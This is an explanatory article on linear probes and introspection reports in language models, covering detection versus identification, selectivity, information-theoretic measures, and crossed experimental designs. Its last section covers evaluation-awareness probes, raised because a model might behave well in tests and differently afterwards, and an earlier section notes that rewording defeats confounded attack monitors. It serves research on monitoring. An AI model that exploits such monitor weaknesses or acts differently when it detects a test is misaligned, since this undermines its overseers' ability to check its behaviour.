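# Probes that detect a model's internal state without identifying its content, and the tests that tell the two apart

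## Detecting a state and identifying it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of intermediate calculations, and researchers can record the numbers at every step. Much recent work tries to interpret those numbers in language models, for instance to find out whether a model's internal state involves a particular topic, a lie, an emotion or a request for help with a cyberattack. The tools range from small statistical classifiers to language models that answer questions about their own processing. Many of these tools can detect that some state is present, but identifying the state is harder, and a high score on an ordinary test often doesn't show whether a tool can do both or only detect.

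### Activations, probes and injection

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position it computes a vector (a list of numbers) called the activation. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) studied a 32-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, in which each activation is 5,120 numbers long. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer takes the running vector at each token position, called the residual stream, and adds its own result to it. Layers also copy information from earlier tokens to later ones through a mechanism called attention, so the residual stream at the end of a prompt can carry traces of something many sentences back.

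An activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and directions in that space often correspond to concepts. Researchers usually find a concept's direction by comparing average activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to "Tell me about" a word, recorded the activation just before the reply began, and subtracted the average activation for other words. If the word is "bread", the difference is the concept vector for bread.

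Such directions serve for measurement and for intervention alike, as *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes in a short history of the technique. The standard measuring tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced for image classifiers. A researcher collects activations, attaches a label to each ("lion in the picture", "no lion") and trains a small classifier to predict the label while the network itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no label the classifier computes

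score = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a learned constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, so it measures how far the activation extends along the direction w. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network, since they take a measurement and leave the network as it was.

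Experimenters can also intervene on a model's state by adding a concept vector to its activations while it runs, which is called injection or steering. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, write this as h′ = h + αv, where v is the concept vector and α is the strength. Injection is useful for testing a reading because the experimenter knows what went into the state, whereas with ordinary text they usually have to guess.

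A monitor is any instrument that people use to flag a model's inputs or behaviour. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version scores every token of the prompt and averages the scores. If the average exceeds a threshold, the system can run a countermeasure instead of continuing the answer.

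### Two separate abilities

Detection means reporting that a state is present, and identification means reporting which state it is. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about injected concepts, measures both as rates. The detection rate is the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injected thought. The false-positive rate is the share of trials without an injection on which it also reports one. The detection rate is informative only alongside the false-positive rate, because a model that always answers yes would have a detection rate of 100%. To measure identification by itself, the experimenters write the start of the model's answer, which says that it has detected an injected thought, and the model only has to name the concept.

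Detection and identification can each occur without the other. In one of the large open models that Lederman and Mahowald tested, the detection rate reached 53.9% at the best layer, while correct identification did not exceed 13.9% at any layer. Conversely, when Lindsey injected the vector for "ocean", the model denied any injected thought but then remarked that the ocean was calm.

### A two-dimensional example

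In a simplified example, activations have two numbers instead of thousands. "Bread" is the vector (1, 0), "ocean" is (0, 1), and a state with no concept is (0, 0). The example compares three ways of reading the state: the length of the vector, a probe with weights (1, 1), and a probe with weights (1, −1). The constant b is zero throughout.

| State | Vector | Length | w = (1, 1) | w = (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
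| No concept | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ocean | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the length and the probe (1, 1) are both perfect detectors, flagging bread and ocean but not the empty state. Neither can distinguish bread from ocean at any threshold, because each gives the same value for both states. The probe (1, −1) separates them by sign.

The activation distinguishes all three states, so the probe loses the distinction when it reads the activation. Alain and Bengio cite the general result behind this, the data processing inequality. If X determines Y (perhaps with some noise) and Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), where I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If X is the concept, Y the activation and Z the probe's score, then the score can contain less information about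 the concept than the activation does, but never more. They also observe that the answer to "lion or no lion?" contains at most one bit of information. Telling three equally likely states apart takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so no yes-or-no alarm can do it, however accurate it is.

The probe (1, −1) also misses some states. A state that contains bread and ocean equally, (1, 1), scores 0, the same as a state with no concept, even though the two cruder readings give it their highest values so far. A concept along a third dimension, to which the probe gives no weight, would also score 0. In practice, identifying a concept means choosing among the alternatives that the probe's maker had in mind.

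Length is a better detector in the toy than in real models, because the toy's empty state is exactly zero and a working model's activations never are. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained probes on seven language models with data about truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes that received only the length of the activation stayed near chance, while probes that received activations rescaled to a common length did about as well as probes on the raw vectors. Length is therefore a poor detector of concepts that arise from ordinary text, but it can detect injected vectors. In their main comparison, Rubin and colleagues added vectors four times as long as a typical activation. The sum of such a vector and a typical activation is at least three times the typical length, whatever the added vector stands for. The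 probe (1, 1) applies to real models better than length does, since a probe can rely entirely on direction and still fail to distinguish concepts.

### Coarse readings and confounded readings

A coarse reading tracks a broad aspect of a state and takes the same value for states with different content. Length and the probe (1, 1) both give coarse readings of the toy states. A confounded reading tracks something else that happened to accompany the label in the training data.

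A third coordinate shows the difference. It is 1 when the text is in capital letters and 0 otherwise. Suppose that in the training data, every text about bread is in capitals and every text without a concept is in lower case. The threshold stays at 0.5, and the task is to flag bread.

| Text | Vector | Coarse: w = (1, 1, 0) | Confounded: w = (0, 0, 1) | Specific: w = (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
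| Bread, capitals | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No concept, lower case | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread, lower case | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ocean, lower case | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| No concept, capitals | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The training data contain only the top two rows. A test set built the same way also contains only those rows, and all three probes classify it perfectly. The probes differ on the lower rows. The coarse probe still detects bread in lower case, and its one mistake is to flag ocean as well. The confounded probe misses lower-case bread, flags capitals when no concept is present, and is right about ocean only by luck. Someone with the coarse probe could keep it and claim only that it detects the presence of some concept, or retrain it with ocean among the negative examples. The confounded probe never measured a concept, so fixing it requires data in which bread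 sometimes appears without capitals and capitals sometimes appear without bread.

Published experiments contain confounds of this sort. In some, a language model sees worked examples and must predict labels computed from its own activations, and success seems to show that the model has access to those activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, gave the same task to simple classifiers that received only the initial embeddings of the input words, the vectors that exist before any layer has processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the language models, so the task can be done from the input words alone. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained models to report how active one of their own neurons was. On ordinary text, the reports closely followed the true values. When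 the experimenters overwrote the neuron's value, reports about neurons in late layers mostly stopped following it, which means that the models had been relying on something correlated with the neuron. Tang, Kim and colleagues call this "causal bypass".

Whether a reading is coarse or confounded depends on the claim it is used to support. Singh and colleagues point out that in Lindsey's design the model's state is unusual on exactly the trials where the experimenter has tampered with it, so a signal of unusualness scores the same as a signal of tampering. That signal is coarse if it is used to identify the injected concept, but confounded if it is used to show that someone tampered with the activations, because a strange prompt can make a state unusual without any tampering.

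Both kinds of reading lack content-specific access. A reader, whether probe or model, has this access when its output changes with what the state represents while strength, format and other cues stay equal. Lower-case "bread" and "ocean" make a fair test because their vectors have the same length and their texts the same format. Of the three probes, only (1, −1, 0) gives them different scores. A reader that answered "bread" whenever anything was present would be right on every bread trial, so correct answers alone would not establish content-specific access.

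### What a reading can capture short of content

Partial access falls between no access and content-specific access. It covers some aspects of a state but not what the state represents. Five such aspects recur in the research.

- Presence is the barest. A reader registers that an experimenter has added something to the activations, and gives the same answer for bread as for ocean.
- Strength is how much of the concept there is. In the toy, (0, 2) is twice as long as (0, 1), and one can see that without knowing that the second coordinate means ocean. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that a small Llama model could compare the strengths of injections with 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.
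- Position is where in the text the state occurs, for example in the fourth sentence of nine. A probe that Rubin and colleagues trained picked out the altered sentence on 80.2% of trials when the added vector was a random direction, which stands for nothing, and on 86.1% when it was a concept vector. Guessing would give 11.1%.
- Departure from the usual is a mismatch between the state and its context. If a model is halfway through a tax question, a strong bread vector and a strong ocean vector are equally out of place. Lindsey allows that a model's recognition of an injected thought may capture no more than this.
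- Broad category is the nearest to content. A probe may respond to everything about computer security, so that a request to break into a server and a request to protect one get the same score.

A reading can be right about a state's strength, its location and whether it is out of place without identifying its content. For example, "something strong and out of place in sentence four" fits bread, ocean and a random vector equally well.

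### Three kinds of reader

A trained probe outputs a number. The name for what that number measures, such as "deception", comes from the person who labelled the training data, so a probe can have a specific name even if it detects something broader.

A model can also report on itself when someone asks whether it notices anything in its own processing. It can name a concept even when the internal signal behind its answer showed only that something was present. A report of specific content is a confabulation if the model's evidence doesn't support it. Even a correct name doesn't prove much by itself. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* remarks that if an experimenter adds a "bread" direction in a late layer, it is unsurprising that the model outputs the word "bread".

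A verbaliser is a language model that takes activations, often from a different model, as input and describes them in words. Because it writes fluently, it carries the same risk of confabulation.

A probe's success at detecting a model's internal state does not mean the model can report that state. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reports that a linear probe could recover an intervention at every later depth tested, up to the last layers before the answer. This shows that a trace of the intervention was available to the model, but not whether the model's own report draws on it. At an early stage of training in Rubin and colleagues' main experiment, the probe located the altered sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance.

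### Acting on an alarm

The difference between detection and identification matters in practice once someone acts on a probe's output. Kramár and colleagues chose cyberattacks as their test case partly because harmful requests closely resemble common, valuable requests from people who defend computer systems. Suppose a service receives 10,000 security questions a day, ten of them from attackers. A probe that detects only that a question is about security would flag all ten, along with the other 9,990. The same probe would score perfectly on a test that compared attackers' questions with questions about cooking.

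A coarse alarm gives the operator a fair reason to examine a request more closely, provided that doing so takes few resources. Kramár and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which a full language model examines a request only when the probe's score falls in an uncertain middle range. Blocking every flagged request, or suspending the accounts behind them, makes sense only if the probe detects attacks specifically. In the invented service, it would shut out 999 legitimate questions for every attack it stopped. With a confounded alarm, even the closer examination may be spent on the wrong requests, and the lack of an alarm doesn't show that a request is safe. If the cue was a phrase common to the attacks in the training data, an attacker who words the request differently will not set off the alarm.

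## What a probe's score can and cannot show

A probe's accuracy depends both on what the activations contain and on what the probe learned from its labelled examples. Suppose a probe labels each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb or another part of speech, and gets 97% right. The network may have computed each word's part of speech, so that the probe only has to read it off. Or the activations may only make it easy to identify each word, and the probe may have memorised that "dog" is usually a noun. Much of the theory of probing comes from researchers who looked for grammar in language models and ran into this ambiguity.

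### Control tasks and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task that requires memorising. They used ELMo, an early language model, and a standard collection of English sentences with each word labelled with one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags.
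2. Give the word that tag wherever it occurs. "Dog" might become a preposition in every sentence.
3. Train the same type of probe twice on the same activations, once with the real tags and once with the random ones.
4. Subtract the accuracy on the random tags from the accuracy on the real tags. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random tags follow no rule of grammar, so nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent them. To predict a tag correctly, the probe has to identify the word from its activation and have memorised the tag paired with that word in the probe's training data. For words absent from that data, its predictions are no better than guesses.

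| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer lets a probe combine features before it classifies them. The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags. The large one reaches 92.8% on the random tags, so it could have got most of its 97.3% by memorising words, regardless of what the network encodes about grammar, though this doesn't prove that it did. The linear probe is almost as accurate on the real tags with much less capacity to memorise, so its score is better evidence about the activations.

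Selectivity can also change how two layers compare. In part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognise from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe's small advantage there may come from word identity rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

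### What the control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang say that only the probe itself can learn a control task. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested the stronger assumption that control accuracy measures the probe alone. They compared two ordinary probes with a method that has no separate classifier. This method appends the word to be tagged to the sentence and trains a prefix of artificial tokens that leads the language model GPT-2 to output the tag.

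The two usual checks gave conflicting results for prompting. On a copy of GPT-2 with randomly reset weights, prompting got 13.1% of the real tags right, barely more than the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, suggesting that it learns almost nothing by itself. But on the trained GPT-2, prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for a probe with hidden layers and 40.8 for a linear probe.

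Li and colleagues then ran the control task on the randomly reset network. Control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting, from 69.6% to 45.7% for the probe with hidden layers, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe, so it did not depend only on the probe. The network never represented the random tags, but it did represent the identity of each word, which a probe needs to memorise anything about words.

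Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers fits this explanation, since the same linear probe had a control accuracy of 71.2% on one layer and 65.2% on the next. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations it reads. It works well for choosing between probes on the same activations, but a difference in selectivity between layers or models may only mean that word identity is more accessible in one of them.

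High selectivity doesn't show that a reading is specific, either. In the earlier example with bread and capital letters, a linear probe has only three weights and a constant, so it couldn't memorise random labels for thousands of words. Its selectivity would be high even if it detected only capitals. Random labels test only for memorising, so other confounds need their own control labels.

### The information is already in the input

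Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to selectivity on more general grounds. If the purpose of probing is to find out how much a representation contains about a label, they argue, then the quantity to estimate is mutual information:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here T is the label and R the activation. H(T) is the entropy of the label, the average uncertainty about it in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, because that would require the true probability of every label given every possible activation. A probe provides an estimate. Its average loss in bits, the mean of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct label, is at least H(T | R), apart from sampling error on a finite test set. Therefore

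I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's average loss).

A probe thus gives a lower bound, which tightens as the probe improves. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex. They see nothing wrong with memorising, since it is part of knowing a language, and point out that the ideal probe for a control task is a lookup table.

Their main theorem makes the quantity itself less interesting. The sentence determines the activations, so by the data processing inequality the activations contain no more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences ever produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, then someone could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. The activations therefore contain no less information either:

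I(T; sentence) = I(T; activations).

For any label that describes the text, a perfect probe would find exactly as much information about that label in a network's activations as in the text itself. If such a probe detected sarcasm, for example, its success would be evidence about language rather than about the network. Pimentel and colleagues recommend instead studying how easily the information can be extracted.

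The theorem does not apply when an experimenter injects a concept vector. The text alone then no longer determines the activations, which can contain information about the vector that appears nowhere in the text. This is one reason injected concepts make cleaner tests than concepts that arise from a prompt.

### Information that a limited reader can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, formalise ease of extraction by limiting the reader's computation. In their example, encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but are useless to a person who can't break the code.

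The definition starts from a set V of permitted predictors, for instance all linear probes. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average loss that any predictor in V achieves on the label Y when it receives X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest loss without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller V it can be much lower.

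The two-number activations from the earlier example show how large the gap can be. The first number is 1 if bread is present, and the second is 1 if ocean is present. The label is "yes" if exactly one concept is present, and all four combinations are equally common.

| State | Vector | Exactly one concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | no |
| Bread | (1, 0) | yes |
| Ocean | (0, 1) | yes |
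| Both | (1, 1) | no |

The vector determines the label completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But no straight line separates the "yes" points from the "no" points. A linear probe with probabilistic output can do no better than give every state a probability of one half, which it could do without the vector, so the usable information for such a probe is 0 bits.

If we add a third number, the product of the first two, the weights (1, 1, −2) give scores of 0, 1, 1 and 0. These match the label exactly, so the linear probe now has 1 bit of usable information. The product adds no new information because it is computed from numbers already in the vector. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because it only makes existing information more usable. A network's layers can do the same for its input, so comparing layers with a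 simple probe can be informative even though the inequality rules out any gain in total information.

The same idea can be used to test whether activations add anything to a simpler explanation. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline, such as the input words, with the activations set to zero, and a second probe on the baseline and the activations together. The reduction in loss from the first probe to the second measures what the activations add to the baseline. Singh and colleagues' comparison with input embeddings, described earlier, had a similar purpose.

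Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by the effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and who wants to transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next portion, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the receiver has all the labels. The message is short if the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, because the probe learns the pattern early and the remaining labels take few bits, but it stays long if the probe has to memorise the labels.

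Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's tasks with a large probe. On ELMo's embedding layer, which represents each word without its context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%. Accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better. But the description length was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits against 302. Across ten probes of different sizes and depths, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random tags in eight, while the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

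Usable information is the relevant quantity for a monitoring service, because the service can act only on what its own probe extracts. But a probe can extract information that the network does not use, so showing that the network uses it requires an intervention.

### When a probe fails

A probe that performs at chance is weak evidence that the information is absent. The bound from Pimentel and colleagues is only a lower bound. It uses the probe's loss to calculate the minimum number of bits the activation contains, so the true amount could be much higher when the loss is high. The linear probe on bread and ocean performed at chance even though the vector completely determined the label.

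Real probes miss information too. Hewitt and Liang also trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. Their simplest probe was right 89.0% of the time, and one with two hidden layers was right 93.9% of the time. When Li and colleagues tested two ways of getting the grammatical type of a phrase from GPT-2, a linear probe reached 71.3% and prompting reached 86.7%. The linear probe read only the last layer, while prompting used the whole network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of linearity. But someone who had tried only the linear probe would have underestimated how much of this information can be extracted from GPT-2.

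Pimentel and colleagues found cases where a probe must have missed information that the activations contained. They compared activations from BERT, another early language model, with fastText vectors, which represent a word without its sentence. In theory the BERT activation identifies the word, so it can't contain less information about the word's part of speech than the fastText vector does. For Turkish, however, probes trained on a limited amount of data left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech when using BERT activations, but only 0.23 when using fastText vectors.

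Braun (2026) concludes in *Excess Separability* that a failed linear probe shows only that a property is not linearly decodable from the activations tested. The property may be present at another layer or token position, or in a form that a different probe could read. A failure is stronger evidence of absence if the same type of probe, trained on the same number of examples, succeeds with a comparable property that is known to be present, because a shortage of data or a mistake in the code is then a less likely explanation. Failure across many layers and several types of probe is stronger evidence still, but it isn't proof.

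### Why a yes-or-no label is not enough

Selectivity and description length both evaluate a probe against a label without testing the label itself. If the label only marks whether a concept is present, "yes" is correct whichever concept is present, so telling concepts apart doesn't improve the probe's score. More data doesn't help, because the additional examples are labeled the same way.

Adding ocean to the negative examples, the earlier remedy for the coarse bread probe, helps only with ocean and doesn't show how the probe responds to fear. Using a yes-or-no label for each concept, with all the other concepts as negatives, amounts to an identification test.

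Scores on a scale have the same limitation. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight language models rate their own wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity from 0 to 9, and trained a probe for each state. When they steered a model along the probe's direction for one state, the rating of that state moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But when they compared each rating with all four probes at the start of the model's answer, the matching probe had the strongest association in only 9 of the 32. Picking a probe at random would give 8 on average, although a finer comparison did find some preference for the matching probe. In one Llama model, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Steering one state at a time and checking only its own rating could not have shown that a rating was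 more strongly associated with another state's probe.

### Measuring identification

A test of identification needs several concepts and a record of which one the reader named on each trial. Mutual information can then summarise the record. This time it relates the true concept C to the report R:

I(C; R) = Σ p(c, r) log₂ [ p(c, r) / (p(c) p(r)) ] = H(R) − H(R | C)

The sum runs over all pairs of concept and report. It is zero exactly when the reader gives each report at the same rate for every concept. If the concepts are equally common, its maximum is log₂ of the number of concepts, reached when the concept can always be determined from the report.

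In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher injects four concepts at equal strength, 100 times each, and also runs 100 trials without an injection. Reader A detects 80% of the injections and always labels the concept "ocean".

| Injected | "bread" | "ocean" | "fear" | "joy" | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Ocean | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Fear | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
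| Joy | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| No injection | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Reader B also detects 80%, and usually gives the right name.

| Injected | "bread" | "ocean" | "fear" | "joy" | Nothing detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 68 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Ocean | 4 | 68 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Fear | 4 | 4 | 68 | 4 | 20 |
| Joy | 4 | 4 | 4 | 68 | 20 |
| No injection | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95 |

Both readers detect 320 of 400 injections and raise 5 false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A common summary of detection is the AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half; 0.5 is chance. If "detected" scores 1 and "nothing" scores 0, the probability that a random injection trial scores higher than a random trial without one is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the probability of a tie is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.23. Both readers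 therefore have an AUROC of 0.76 + 0.23/2 = 0.875.

For the names, take the 320 detections. Reader A is right on the 80 that were ocean, which is 25%. Reader B is right on 4 × 68 = 272, or 85%. Reader A's report never varies, so H(R) = 0 and the mutual information is 0. Reader B uses each name 80 times, so H(R) = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. For any given concept it says the right name 85% of the time and each wrong name 5% of the time:

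H(R | C) = −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits

The mutual information on detected trials is therefore about 2 − 0.85 = 1.15 bits. Over all 400 injections it is 0.8 × 1.15 ≈ 0.92 bits, because a missed injection provides no information about the concept when every concept is missed equally often.

| Measure | Reader A | Reader B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 80% |
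| False-positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Correct names, share of detections | 25% | 85% |
| Correct names, share of all injections | 20% | 68% |
| Mutual information, detections only | 0 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Mutual information, all injections | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

Only the four measures that use the names can distinguish the readers, not the three detection measures. Identification accuracy is easier to understand than mutual information, but it depends on the mix of concepts. On the ocean trials alone, Reader A names every detected injection correctly and beats Reader B. If ocean made up 70% of the injections, Reader A's accuracy on detections would rise to 70% without any change in its behaviour, while its mutual information would stay at zero.

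Accuracy also treats all errors alike. A reader that outputs "bread" for both bread and ocean, and "fear" for both fear and joy, is right half the time. Its mutual information on detections is 1 bit, because it reliably separates things from emotions. A reader that is also right half the time but otherwise picks a wrong name at random has only 0.21 bits.

Mutual information does not measure whether the names are correct. A reader that says "ocean" for bread, "fear" for ocean, "joy" for fear and "bread" for joy is never right, but it scores the full 2 bits because each report corresponds to exactly one concept. A trained probe with its labels mixed up would behave this way. Researchers should therefore report both accuracy and mutual information, along with the full table of concepts and reports.

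Including undetected trials or using a small sample can make the mutual information misleadingly greater than zero. If a reader always says "ocean" but detects 95% of ocean injections and 75% of the others, the mutual information over all injections is about 0.04 bits, although the name never changes. Using only detected trials removes this effect. Small samples also inflate the estimate. With four concepts and four names, a reader that names concepts at random would show about 0.02 bits on average with 320 detections and about 0.16 bits with 40. Shuffling the concept labels many times and repeating the calculation shows how much to expect from chance.

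### A measured case

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) report both detection and mutual information for an open model with 32 billion parameters. They injected a vector for one of nine concepts while the model processed the first turn of a conversation, removed the vector, and then asked the model about it. When the prompt explained how a model might have access to its earlier states, the probability of answering "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without.

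To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had the model choose a number from a shuffled list of the concepts. They took the answer probabilities from layer 62 of 64, where the signal was strongest, and excluded the "no injection" option before computing mutual information. With the same prompt, the mutual information was 1.05 bits out of a possible log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

This number combines very different results for individual concepts. The reading named "programming" in 99.7% of the trials with programming, but this partly reflects a habit, like Reader A's record on ocean, because it named "programming" in 43.0% of all trials. It named "truth" in another 32.1%. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues correct for this by dividing the rate at which the reading names a concept when it is present by the rate at which it names it overall. The ratio is 2.3 for programming and 8.1 for love, which the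 reading named in 38.9% of the trials with love and 4.8% of all trials. Bread, at 0.2% in both cases, has a ratio of 1.0, which means no identification at all. Averaged over the nine concepts, the reading was correct about 30% of the time, against 11% for guessing.

So the reading contains information about content for some concepts but hardly any for others. Identification also did not reliably accompany detection. Across 24 versions of the prompt, the two were correlated in this model (0.68), but two larger models showed no significant correlation. The highest mutual information, 1.66 bits, came from a prompt with which detection was at chance.

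Pearson-Vogel and colleagues argue that generic noise can't explain the result, since noise wouldn't produce different answers for different concepts. They accept Lederman and Mahowald's point that such a reading shows only that the injected concept still affects the model's processing, not that the model recognises it as injected.

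## Experiments that separate the target from its usual cues

If a probe detects capital letters instead of bread, test data that separate the two can reveal it, but selectivity can't. In a crossed design, every value of the target occurs with every value of the cue, so neither predicts the other. A yes-or-no target and a yes-or-no cue give four groups of examples, called cells, and ordinary training data often fill only two.

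The clearest example concerns evaluation awareness, a model's internal distinction between being tested and being used. A model that tells the two apart could behave well in a safety test and differently afterwards, so developers want to detect the distinction. This is difficult because tests often differ from ordinary use in format as well. Many consist of multiple-choice questions in a fixed layout, while ordinary users write informal requests.

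### Probes that beat simple baselines

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for the distinction between evaluation and deployment in the activations of an open Llama model with 70 billion parameters. They computed each probe as a direction, the difference between two average activations. In one example, a question about whether the model knows it is being evaluated is answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in the other, and the direction comes from the difference in activations at the answer token. They balanced the answer options A and B in every training set so that the letter would not predict the label. To score a new prompt, they measured how far each token's activation extends along the direction and took the average.

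Nguyen and colleagues built six such probes and tested them on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which contains prompts typical of tests and prompts typical of real use. The AUROCs ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. The top figure is somewhat inflated because that probe's training data came from the same dataset and because they used these questions to choose the best of 80 layers for each probe.

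Nguyen and colleagues compared a different probe, with an AUROC of 0.816, against simple alternatives. Prompt length alone reached 0.584, the number of special characters 0.598, and a random direction 0.517. They conclude that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation rather than just exploiting spurious correlations.

The baselines show that the probe does more than measure length or count special characters, but they don't rule out that it responds to a multiple-choice layout. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. The probe also classified some real users' maths questions as tests, presumably because they resemble benchmark problems.

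### Crossing context with format

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied a prompt's context independently of its format. The context was either a test or ordinary use, which researchers call deployment, and the format was either the rigid layout of a benchmark or the free form of a chat message.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from three standard benchmarks (MMLU, ARC, GSM8K) | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
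| Casual format | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning | User requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

The standard probe followed the usual procedure and trained on only two cells, benchmark questions and casual user requests, where context and format coincide. Devbunova first matched the lengths of these two groups, since the typical benchmark question was more than twice as long as the typical request (248 characters against 113). A second probe, with what she calls paired training, learned from all four cells. Both were linear probes on the last token's activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters. At layer 24, they classified the following shares of prompts as evaluation:

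| Probe | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

Two averages summarise each row. The effect of context is the difference between evaluation and deployment at the same format, averaged over the two formats. The effect of format is the difference between benchmark and casual at the same context, averaged over the two contexts. For the standard probe these are

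context: [(98.8 − 94.5) + (0.0 − 0.0)] / 2 ≈ 2 points

format: [(98.8 − 0.0) + (94.5 − 0.0)] / 2 ≈ 97 points.

For the paired probe, the effect of context is about 96 points and the effect of format about 3. If all four cells count equally, the standard probe is right 51% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, even though it is almost perfect on the two cells that it learned from. (It had no held-out examples for those two cells, so its figures there would be high in any case.)

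The deployment column gives the cleanest comparison because it contains user requests before and after rewriting. Putting the requests into benchmark format raised the share classified as evaluation from 0.0% to 94.5%. When Devbunova had them rewritten in a formal academic tone but kept their layout, the share stayed near zero, so the probe responds to the template and not to formal language. The result was nearly identical at every layer she reports, from 8 to 31.

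Rewriting a prompt to change one cue can easily introduce another, and this led an early version of the experiment to understate the effect. The language model that rewrote the requests sometimes also filled in an answer, and with those answers present the standard probe flagged only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites. After Devbunova removed the answers, the probe flagged 94% to 95%.

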